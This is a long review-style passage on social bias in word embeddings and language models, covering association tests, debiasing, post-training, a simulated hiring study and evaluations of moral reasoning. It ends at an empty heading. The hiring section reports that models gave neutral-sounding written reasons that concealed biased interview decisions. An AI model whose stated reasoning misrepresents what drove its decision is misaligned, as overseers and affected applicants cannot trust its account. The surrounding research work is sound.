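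Whether an association is a prejudice can also depend on its use. In the draft, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) imagine two programs that both associate certain jobs with men. The association is harmful in a program meant to assess applicants, but a program meant to work out from old job advertisements whether men or women held those jobs needs that information. The vectors are the same in both cases, so inspecting them could not show whether the association is acceptable.

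Word statistics also lose the writer's attitude. Harald Korneliussen, who commented on the announcement, suspected that a text complaining about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in an embedding. The complaint puts "men" and "programming" close together, just as a sexist joke would.

The draft argues that people can identify prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so nobody can eliminate it "purely algorithmically". The reasoning needs two corrections. First, harmful consequences are not enough to identify a prejudice. People's dislike of wasps has bad consequences for wasps, but few would call it a prejudice. The hiring experiment measured a consequence, the gap in interview offers, but identifying prejudice there also requires the premise that employers should not treat equally qualified applicants differently because of their names.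 Second, a prejudice may have no consequences, since somebody may despise his neighbours and never act on it. The draft's conclusion survives both corrections, because they make identifying a prejudice depend on moral judgement as well as on facts.

An embedding gives each word a single vector, but a modern language model processes whole passages and can learn that many writers call the association between Black names and unpleasant things racist. A developer could use such a model to flag likely prejudices, but it would be predicting what people call prejudice, much as Delphi predicts what crowdworkers call wrong. If its training texts came from a society that saw nothing wrong with a prejudice, the model would have little basis for flagging it.

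Even today the answer is sometimes unclear. An earlier IAT study found that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and the draft raises the questions of whether this is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. Bridewell and colleagues add that when the only available data come from an unjust society, developers who want a fair model have no data on the society they would prefer.

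Algorithms can still help find prejudice. Once someone has decided that first names should not make a person seem less pleasant, the WEAT can test for that association in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In this study, psychologists had already decided what to look for when they chose the groups and wrote the lists.

### The draft and the article

The draft was titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The published title drops "necessarily" and changes "human" to "human-like". The main figures stayed the same, including the effect sizes of 1.50, 1.41 and 1.81 and the correlation of 0.90 for occupations, but several claims about them became more modest.

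In the draft, the researchers wrote that an AI system that draws on the knowledge in human language "will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices". In the article, they say that a system that learns enough to understand and produce language will also acquire historic cultural associations, "some of which can be objectionable". This is still a confident prediction, but it no longer implies that all such systems must be prejudiced. The researchers also claimed in the draft that embeddings pick up the entire spectrum of human biases in language, but in the article they only raise the possibility that language reflects all implicit biases, and call for more research.

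The draft reported significant and large effects in every experiment with the news text. The article corrects this, reporting that the test on young and old people's names failed. It still describes the remaining effects as large, although the effect for race was 0.58, below the conventional threshold of 0.8.

The word "necessarily" is more convincing for bias in the broad sense than for prejudice. A program could hardly learn a language without learning regularities from text, such as that nurses work in hospitals. But this does not show that it must also learn to associate African American names with unpleasant things. The drop from 1.41 to 0.58 suggests that the strength of a particular prejudice depends on the text or the program, and the disappearance of the age effect suggests that an association can be missing. In any case, two embeddings of mostly English text could not have established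 what every language must contain.

The draft's boldest claim was that "bias is meaning". Hal Daumé III, a researcher in language technology, questioned it in a comment on the announcement. He accepted that "doctor" is correlated with men, but did not see how being male could be part of what the word means. If the researchers had defined meaning to include such correlations, he added, their result would be true by definition. Bryson replied that it may be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning". In her view, a word's meaning consists of the expectations people have about its use.

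Daumé's objection is strong. Somebody who hears of a doctor and pictures a man may be surprised when a woman walks in, but will not conclude that she can't be a doctor. A speaker who thought that "doctor" meant a male physician would have misunderstood the word. An embedding does not separate what a word means from what people expect of the things it names, because it uses the same counts for both. This does not settle whether meaning works the same way for people. The article says only that the results support the distributional hypothesis, the view that the contexts in which words occur capture much of what we mean by meaning.

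The researchers also changed how they define prejudice. In the draft, a prejudice is an unacceptable bias. In the article, a bias is "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and an action based on such a bias is "prejudiced". The article's distinction fits the view that people can hold an association without acting on it. In the draft, the researchers used that view to argue against removing associations from embeddings and for controlling what a system does with them.

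In an update to her announcement of the draft, Bryson (2016) called the *Science* article "way better and more accurate" and wrote that she and her co-authors were slightly mortified by parts of the earlier version. She credited the journal's reviewers and editors with the improvement.

### Objections to the word lists

Some critics object that a WEAT's result depends on which words the researchers choose. This is easiest to see when X and Y contain one word each. The standard deviation is then half the distance between the two words' scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are identical. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used such lists to make "door" score as either more male or more female than "curtain" by changing the gendered words used for comparison.

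Caliskan and colleagues limited their freedom to choose words by using lists that psychologists had published for earlier studies. They had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the text, and they removed the same number of European American names at random. But a published list can still be poorly suited to the purpose. The list of unpleasant words in the main test on race includes "poverty" and "jail". Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be poor or in prison, so some of the association may come from accurate reports about inequality rather than from dislike. That would not make the association harmless.

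As a partial check, the researchers retested the names from the hiring experiment with a shorter list, whose unpleasant words were general ones such as "horrible", "nasty" and "awful". The effect remained without "poverty" and "jail", but its size fell from 1.50 to 1.28 in the web text and from 1.24 to 0.72 in the news text. The shorter list also used different pleasant words, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

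The test on illness is less convincing. Its words for mental illness are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed". Most of these usually describe passing moods, so their association with "temporary" may have little to do with how people regard mental illness. A high effect size can't reveal this mistake, because the program has no information about what the researchers meant the words to represent.

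### Objections to the human test

Psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures. Critics argue that people's scores poorly predict how they treat members of other groups. Defenders reply that even small effects can matter to society when they influence many decisions. The draft cites a 2016 study by Lee in which participants' scores did not predict how cooperatively they behaved in a laboratory.

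This dispute weakens some conclusions more than others. If the IAT does not measure attitudes that guide behaviour, an embedding that gives similar results need not contain such attitudes either. But the African American names were still closer to the unpleasant words in the text, whatever the IAT measures. Caliskan and colleagues also suggest that replicating the IAT's findings in such a different setting makes the test more credible. That inference is weaker, since people may be quick to pair certain words simply because they have often met them in similar contexts. The two tests would then give similar results even if the IAT revealed more about a participant's culture than about the participant.

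An IAT also differs from a WEAT in scoring each person separately. Psychologists can then average those scores over a group. A WEAT gives something more like an average over everyone whose writing went into the collection. It does not show how much those writers differ, so an effect of 1.41 does not show how many of them were prejudiced. Nobody sampled these writers to represent a population, either.

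### Where human prejudice comes from

The researchers also proposed that, before explaining a person's prejudiced decision in any other way, scientists should rule out the possibility that the person simply reproduced patterns absorbed while learning the language. They called this default explanation a null hypothesis. In the draft, they explain that they did not necessarily expect it to be true in most cases, but thought that simplicity required testing it first.

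In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, Schmidt (2016) objects that evidence of bias in language does not make language the default source of bias. He compares that inference to mistaking correlation for causation, since people could form an attitude elsewhere and then express it in writing. For example, most of us have been stung by wasps and do not need to read about them to dislike them. Schmidt also sees no reason to describe the transmitted associations as information about one's own group and others, as the proposal does. People surely identify with insects more than with flowers, he writes, but they still find flowers more pleasant.

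The article limits the proposal to asking whether learning a language can explain "some of" the way prejudice passes between generations. To answer that, researchers would have to track how people acquire their attitudes. An embedding can show that a prejudice was available in the text, which is enough to make the question worth studying.

### From embeddings to applications

The most practical objection is that a prejudice in an embedding may not reach the decisions of a program that uses it. The draft describes a simple way it could. Suppose a program rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. If "convincing" scores 0.20, a European American actor's name 0.05 and an African American actor's name −0.05, the same praise scores 0.25 for the first actor and 0.15 for the second. These figures are invented, and the researchers call the method a straw man. They also tested Google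 Translate on their 50 occupations. It used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun it used.

In 2021, however, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with the behaviour of hundreds of models trained to identify whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages. One likely reason is that further training on a specific task can weaken an association in the embedding or add new ones. The translation result remains good evidence about that program, but a developer cannot infer from an embedding's WEAT score whether an application built on it will be fair.

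The study still supports its central finding that a standard method, applied to ordinary writing, picked up prejudices along with useful knowledge, although nobody had put them there on purpose. Caliskan and colleagues found the association between names and unpleasantness with two sets of names, two lists of attributes and two embeddings. The objections affect how strong the association is, what it reveals about people and what harm it does, but they give no reason to think it arose by chance.

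That is enough to refute a developer who claims that a system must be free of prejudice because it learned from neutral text. Suppose the welfare office added a program that scores how suspicious applicants' letters sound. The managers could not show that it treats applicants equally by citing its origins or a WEAT of its vocabulary. They would need to run the same letters through the whole program under different names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers, and somebody would have to decide in advance which differences in the scores are unacceptable.

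## Whether learned prejudice can be corrected inside the system

If the welfare office ran the same letters under different names and the scores changed, the program's developers would have to repair it. They could try to remove the prejudice from the numbers that represent the words, or leave those numbers alone and control how the program uses them. Researchers argued over these two approaches for word embeddings in 2016, and developers of language models now face the same choice.

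### Removing a direction from an embedding

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a word2vec embedding, which represents words as vectors, trained on Google News. "Man" minus "woman" gives nearly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", so a program can use subtraction to find "queen" as the female counterpart of "king". The same arithmetic gave "homemaker" as the female counterpart of "computer programmer". The researchers generated 150 pairs of words that differ roughly as "she" differs from "he", and showed each pair to ten American crowdworkers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs, including nurse and surgeon.

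To remove the stereotypes, the researchers first looked for a gender direction. They took ten pairs such as she/he and daughter/son, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the single direction that best accounts for all ten differences. One pair would have been unreliable, because a word like "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. They then removed this direction, g, from the vector w of every word that should be neutral:

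new w = (w − (w·g)g) / length of (w − (w·g)g)

Here w·g is the sum of products from the cosine formula, and it measures how far w points in the gender direction. In an invented example, each vector has three numbers and the first measures gender, so g is (1, 0, 0). "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "she" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The cosine of "nurse" is 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Subtracting the gender component from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and stretching this back to a length of 1 gives (0, 1, 0). The cosine is now 0.6 with both pronouns.

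Removing gender bias from a word embedding requires someone to decide which words should be neutral. "Mother" and "king" have a gender by definition, so the researchers left it in place. They picked 218 such words with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words. They admit that the choice is partly subjective. For example, nursing is a profession open to anyone, but only women nurse babies. They then made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only in gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. This also removes a useful distinction, because one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it.

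After the repair, crowdworkers saw stereotypes in 6% of the top 150 analogies, down from 19%. The female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points, so the embedding was about as useful as before, at least for those tasks.

Bolukbasi and colleagues worry that applications will amplify the stereotypes in word embeddings. They imagine a search for a computer science student in a university directory where the pages differ only in the students' names. Since the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that uses it could rank John's page above Mary's. They accept that the stereotypes reflect society and might be useful statistics in some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

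### Blindness or awareness

A month later, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), who developed the association test for words, rejected this approach in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the draft of their study. They divide an AI system into perception followed by action, and object that debiasing changes the perception instead of the action. They call this "fairness through blindness". It discards information needed by other applications, such as a program that studies the history of job advertisements. Prejudice can also return through proxies, and developers would have to repeat the debiasing whenever society's understanding of fairness changed.

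Caliskan-Islam and colleagues base their alternative on how people deal with associations. Children absorb associations along with language, but adults also tell them that prejudice is bad, or that gender no longer determines who looks after a family. A person can hear such an instruction once, remember it and act on it. The researchers suggest that AI systems may likewise need an explicit memory that developers can train or program to keep prejudice out of their behavior. They point to cognitive architectures, which combine several kinds of memory and reasoning. Such a system could learn from statistics and still follow rules that people give it directly.

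They admit that this is not easy to turn into an algorithm and call for long-term research with cognitive scientists and ethicists. In the meantime, they recommend choosing training texts with as little prejudice as possible.

The draft overstates one objection when it claims that fighting prejudice in the representation will necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy. Scores on the standard tests barely changed after the repair, although those tests hardly depend on what it removed. A neutralised embedding should no longer show the close match between occupations and labour statistics, which a historian might need. The objection about proxies is more serious, and other researchers later tested it.

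### What remained after the removal

In the example above, suppose "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.768, 0.224). Its cosine with "nurse" is 0.97. Removing gender from both words lowers the cosine only to 0.96, because they were also similar in other ways. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this happens throughout the embedding. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

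They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender association with 99.9% accuracy before the repair and 92.5% after it. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and had it predict the gender association of 4,000 others. It was right for 98.25% of the words before the repair and 88.88% after it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The results were similar for a method that tries to confine gender to one number of each vector during training, so that developers can drop it afterwards.

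These figures do not mean that nine-tenths of the prejudice survived. The most female words included "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so a program that sorts words by subject will reproduce much of the gender division. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for a good reason.

Still, if a classifier can recover a word's gender association, so can a program that screens résumés. It could learn from past decisions to prefer words that men tend to use, without using the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction is a good measure of the bias but does not determine it.

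### Principles and instructions as the explicit layer

Chatbot developers mostly try to control what the draft called action. Post-training changes how a model answers but leaves much of what it has learned from text in place. A chatbot can state that most nurses are women and still decline to assume that a particular nurse is one. Some companies also publish the principles they want their models to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. An organisation that uses a model can also instruct it in the prompt, for example to ignore applicants' race.

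This kind of post-training resembles the 2016 proposal in that the knowledge stays in the system and people can state and revise the rules in ordinary language. But in a hybrid architecture the rules are in a separate component, so an engineer can check whether the program applied them. Post-training adjusts the same weights that carry the associations, and nobody can tell by reading those weights whether a principle governed a particular answer.

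The model also relies on learned patterns to treat a case as one that the principle covers. If the post-training examples were mostly open questions about race or gender, old associations may still shape its answer to a request that looks different. An instruction in the prompt is closer to the explicit memory of the draft because it is separate, readable and easy to change, but it works only if the model's weights give it enough influence over the answer.

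### Tests of explicit and implicit bias

Researchers look for this weakness by comparing explicit bias, which appears in a model's answers to direct questions about a group, with implicit bias, which appears in associations or choices where the group is not the stated subject. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported that models that pass tests of explicit bias still showed pervasive biased associations on their adaptation of the Implicit Association Test.

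Hofmann and Bai then joined a study of the cause, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Both versions had the same pre-training, so the comparison isolates the effect of post-training. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about weapons, guilt and unpleasantness. In an implicit prompt, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In an explicit prompt, it had to rate how far it agreed that black is related to revolvers. The researchers matched the implicit and explicit prompts in length and wording.

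| Share of responses linking "black" with the negative words | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training greatly reduced explicit bias but moved implicit associations much further from neutral. The researchers suspected that the post-trained model was processing "black" as a colour. When they added wording to make clear that they meant colours, the figure for implicit associations was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%.

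To check this, Sun and colleagues examined the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from an association prompt into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. This shifted the post-trained model's answer towards colour, but favoured neither answer by much in the model without post-training. They conclude that post-training teaches a model to be careful about race, but that this care has no effect when the model does not represent the words as being about race.

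If that is right, adding information about race should reduce the bias. The researchers took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the 8B model was processing the association prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also trained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people, which lowered it to 42.4%. Changing only the early layers worked best. That version also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. It failed to give a direct answer in 3.7% of responses, up from 0.7% before, compared with 17.4% when they changed only the late layers.

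This supports the 2016 draft's preference for awareness, since the researchers reduced a bias by adding a concept instead of removing it. The evidence that post-training increases racial prejudice is weaker. If the post-trained model processes "black" as a colour, its association of the word with guilt may come from phrases such as "black mood" and "blacklist". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text people will read, but results based on it are little help in predicting how the model would treat a Black applicant.

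When the test used names, which applicants have, the bias was reversed, and the model linked the negative words more often with the white names. The researchers tested only one family of models, and they warn that strengthening associations with race could have side effects in other uses.

### More groups and more tasks

A wider study covered nine kinds of group, including caste, religion, accent and political party. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts from seven tasks. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2, two versions of Grok 4.1 and the smaller GPT-5.4 models. Two of the tasks were explicit, such as choosing which of two people may eat with the village elders. Four were implicit, such as filling in a blank or continuing a story, and the last, writing a longer text, came in between. For each task the researchers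 calculated a stereotype score:

stereotype score = stereotypical choices / answered prompts

A score of 0.5 is neutral. Refusals do not count as answers, so a model that refuses nearly every prompt can still get a very high score from the few it answers. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.00 on the decision task after answering only 136 of the 2,478 prompts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes on explicit tests and reproduce them on implicit ones, but their averages do not support this as a general rule. Four of the seven models scored higher on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 0.85 on explicit tasks and 0.47 on implicit ones. The results depend heavily on the task. On two implicit tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.99 at filling in blanks and 0.15 at continuing stories.

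Some of the prompts also ask for the stereotype. In one task, the model must assign people to roles "based on common societal perceptions", and in another it must choose who was considered "pure and sacred" from a list of castes. A model that answers "Brahmin" may be making a correct descriptive claim about the caste system. Treating the answer as prejudice assumes that the model endorses the belief or would act on it. Another weakness is that GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers in three of the tasks, including its own, although its verdicts on stereotypes agreed fairly well with those of two of the researchers.

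Another finding depends less on these choices. The models refused to fill in 8.7% of blanks that called for a negative description of a caste, but only 1.0% of those that called for a positive one. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. This is consistent with post-training mostly covering requests that look insulting. A model that readily reserves praise for one group can still harm the others when only one person can be chosen.

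The scores also varied by group, averaging 0.73 for caste and 0.61 for race across all models. On race, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini both scored 0.35, so their answers went against the stereotype more often than with it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers work hardest on the groups that existing tests cover. That explanation is plausible for caste, but scores for gender, which has eight published tests, were no better than those for geographic origin, which has one.

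### A simulated hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job applicants, which is closer to a real decision than pairing words or choosing between a Brahmin and a Chamar with no further details. They took real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed list of fairness principles. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

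The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts, and the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates now differed by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it gave neutral-sounding reasons for the decisions.

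This is the most direct evidence on the instructable layer. Each model was given an explicit, plain-language rule about exactly this kind of decision, yet a few paragraphs about the employer weakened the rule's effect. A developer who had tested only the simple prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Wherever the bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. This is the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, and of the associations in the embeddings. Karvonen and Marks also cite recent tests by An and colleagues, who found differences of only 1–2% in a large study that included job descriptions, and by Wang and colleagues, who found a bias against men. So the prejudices in ordinary text do not necessarily reappear unchanged in a model's decisions. Post-training may have overcorrected them, but to establish that, researchers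 would have to compare the same models before and after post-training.

Karvonen and Marks then tried a repair inside the models. Its first steps resemble the method of 2016. They ran each model on invented texts that differed in race or gender, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages (after rescaling it) as the direction to correct. Setting the activations to zero in this direction damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The researchers therefore moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

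new v = v + (b − v·u)u

In this formula, v is the list of activations, u is the direction, with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint. If the texts about one group averaged 6 along this direction and the texts about the other averaged 2, every résumé would now get a value of 4.

The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. On a general knowledge test, two of the open models lost less than 0.5%, and the Gemma-3 models lost 1% to 3.7%.

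The researchers also tested a proxy for race by replacing the names with membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models became biased here too, and the repair reduced the bias although nobody had designed it for colleges. This is better evidence than the analogies of 2016 because it concerns decisions and includes one of the indirect signals that Gonen and Goldberg warned about. But a résumé contains many other signals, and each would need its own test. The repair also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer who rents a closed model does not have.

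### When blindness helps

These results differ from those of *Aligned but Blind*, where adding race reduced the bias, because the tasks differ. In the association prompts, the model has to process "black" as a word that may refer to people before it can avoid an offensive pairing. In the hiring test, the candidates differ only in the signal of race or gender, so a model that cannot use that signal has no basis for treating them differently.

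Blindness therefore suits decisions in which group membership should make no difference. If the welfare office asked a model whether its letters put immigrants at a disadvantage, blindness would be useless, because the answer depends on who the immigrants are. The 2016 draft also argued that remedies must fit the application, and that advice has held up better than its general preference for awareness.

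Correcting a model's bias also requires a decision about what counts as fair, which can't be read from the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks aim for equal treatment of equal résumés. Most employers would agree with them, and in many places the law requires something close to it. But someone might argue that a Black applicant had to overcome more to earn the same résumé, so some preference is fair. On that view, the models' original behaviour was partly right, though nobody had decided on it or defended it to the applicants who lost out.

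### A test that would settle more

The existing studies measure associations in some models and realistic decisions in others, and they signal race in different ways. A better test would measure both in the same model, before and after post-training, using the same names, dialects and colleges throughout. The test should cover decisions that have real consequences, such as who gets an interview or is investigated, and its prompts should be as detailed as those organisations use. The researchers would then apply each repair in turn (a written instruction, training for awareness, removal of the direction) and repeat both measurements.

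The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% would be a serious warning about post-training if models with stronger associations also showed larger gaps in their decisions, and if a repair that reduced one also reduced the other. If the associations grew while the decisions stayed equal or came to favour the other group, the association prompts would be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found something like this for embeddings.

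The test would need many models to separate these possibilities. It should include the largest recent ones, since the hiring study used models from 2025 or earlier and several models in the 2026 study were small versions.

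## Whether good moral reasoning in text shows moral knowledge

Researchers can check whether a hiring model treats two identical résumés alike, but they have no such simple check for moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about breaking a promise to help a friend move will probably get a sensible answer, which may mention that the friend is relying on the help and that someone else might step in. Researchers disagree about whether such answers show that a model knows something about morality or only that it has learned how people write about it.

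### Performance and competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations). UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, reports that the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

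Suppose a user has promised to help a friend move house. One chatbot advises keeping the promise because the friend is relying on the help. Another gives the same advice in the same words because texts about friends and promises usually give it. If the user adds that the friend has just hired a removal firm, only the first chatbot has a basis for changing its advice. Basing advice on the morally relevant facts does not require feelings or consciousness, so behaviour can be evidence of this competence.

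Most existing tests would not distinguish the two chatbots. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that they mostly check whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared scenarios. A model trained on thousands of discussions of promises can do this by imitation. May points out that the training text also contains the standard test questions and experts' commentary on the answers. Some evaluations do assess a model's reasons, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the state of these evaluations, reports that they typically use surface checks or subjective ratings, and do not test whether the reasons support the decision.

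*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Researchers can trace some causes of an answer inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations.

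Moral reasoning also has several parts, and a model may be good at one and bad at another. An adviser has to notice that the friend is relying on the help, decide whether this matters more than the rent, and give advice that fits that decision. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, separates these skills from practical competence, the disposition to act on the reasons one recognises, which someone who reasons well about ethics can still lack.

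### Listing the considerations

Chiu and colleagues introduced MoReBench, an ambitious test of moral reasoning, in 2025. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a way to assess whether models' decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or only surface-level compliance. Philosophers wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each of 1,000 dilemmas, with 10 to 30 criteria weighted by importance. For the broken promise, one criterion might be that the answer considers whether the friend could still find other help. A model analyses each dilemma in writing, and a second language model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Even strong models scored only about 60–75%.

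Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should cover, while the models each wrote a single analysis, and a good analysis does not mention every relevant point. Nobody had asked philosophers to write analyses under the same conditions, so a score of 70% might be better or worse than philosophers would get.

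Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics for a sample of 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had. GPT-OSS-120B, the model used as the judge in MoReBench, then decided whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in the tested model's rubric.

| Model | Score of the model's open-ended analysis | Philosophers' points captured by the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
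| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They conclude that models can identify the morally relevant facts of a dilemma and turn them into considerations. The small models' results, in the last four rows, complicate this conclusion. The three large models average about 15 points more than the small ones in the open-ended analyses but only about 3 points more in the rubrics, where LLaMA 3.1 8B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

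Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have learned the considerations from text but do not organise them well in an essay. Alternatively, the measure may be too easy to satisfy. A list can include considerations like honesty, fairness and the effects on everyone involved, which suit almost any dilemma, and a lenient judge would find many of the philosophers' points in them. One could separate these explanations by scoring each dilemma with a rubric the model wrote for a different one. If the mismatched rubrics still captured, say, 70% of the philosophers' points, most of the 89% would reflect general familiarity with moral questions.

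The criteria that appeared only in the models' rubrics give some reason to suspect this. On another set of 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' rubrics with those of 11 models. They counted 5,748 instances of a criterion that only the model had included and 2,542 that only the philosopher had. But 2,559 of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, which are good habits in any essay. The philosophers more often added duties and specific consequences, such as damage to a career. The models also added some substantive points that the philosophers missed, including many about deception and manipulation.

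Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers worded many criteria too narrowly. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for criteria that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, so the original wording explains much of the models' apparent weakness.

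After the changes, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. A test on which such different models do about equally well may measure something both can do, or it may have become too easy. Suppose a philosopher wants the answer to consider that the friend has a bad back and cannot lift boxes alone. Rewriting this as "considers the friend's situation" makes the criterion more general, but it also removes a detail that someone would notice only by thinking about the case.

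Language models also did much of the measuring. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), which Lazar co-wrote, compares using models to judge one another's moral sensitivity to students marking each other's homework. The judge in the rubric study only had to recognise points in a text, which is closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgement. But if models share a tendency to treat vaguely similar points as the same, a model judge will not catch the error. People could check for this by marking a sample of the rubrics themselves.

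### Noticing what matters among distractions

Written dilemmas usually leave out most irrelevant details, while a real request for advice may come in the middle of a long story about a bad week. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with lay people and philosophers. On standard scenarios, judges who didn't know who wrote the answers rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant detail, several models did worse than the people. The test had twelve cases, which Lazar now considers too few.

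Irrelevant emotional context may also affect models' moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) found it can shift these judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

In their 2026 study, Kilov and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They selected 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-5.4. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, first on its own and then with something irrelevant added. The addition was one of 30 short emotional stories from the study by Shaw and colleagues, extra detail, or an unrelated earlier conversation. To compare the two lists, the researchers turned each feature into a vector, found its closest match in the other list by cosine similarity, and averaged the similarity scores.

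The average similarity between the lists with and without distractions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists for unrelated scenarios. The similarity for a much smaller model, with half a billion weights, fell to about the level of unrelated scenarios under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect failure.

This result is compatible with the one Zhu and Lazar report from Shaw and colleagues, because that study looked at judgements, while Kilov and colleagues looked at lists of features. A juror who has just watched a sad film might list the same facts about the defendant as before but judge him more leniently. Models may likewise pick out the same considerations after a distraction but weigh them differently.

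The similarity measure is also coarse. Suppose a model lists ten features, each with a closest match of 0.88, and a distraction lowers the match for the decisive feature to 0.60. The average falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. Zhu and Lazar, who used a similar measure for part of their own study, warn that embeddings are not sensitive to normative content. "The friend agreed" and "the friend refused" might therefore be scored as very similar even though they call for opposite advice. The researchers also preferred scenarios that scored highest on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, which probably made the relevant features easier to find.

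Kilov and colleagues admit that a model giving generic answers would appear perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated scenarios helps detect this, because a model that always gave the same list would score just as highly on those. Every model's similarity score was at least 0.16 lower for unrelated scenarios. This suggests that the models responded to the particular scenario, although it does not show that they found everything important in it.

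### Weighing one wrong against another

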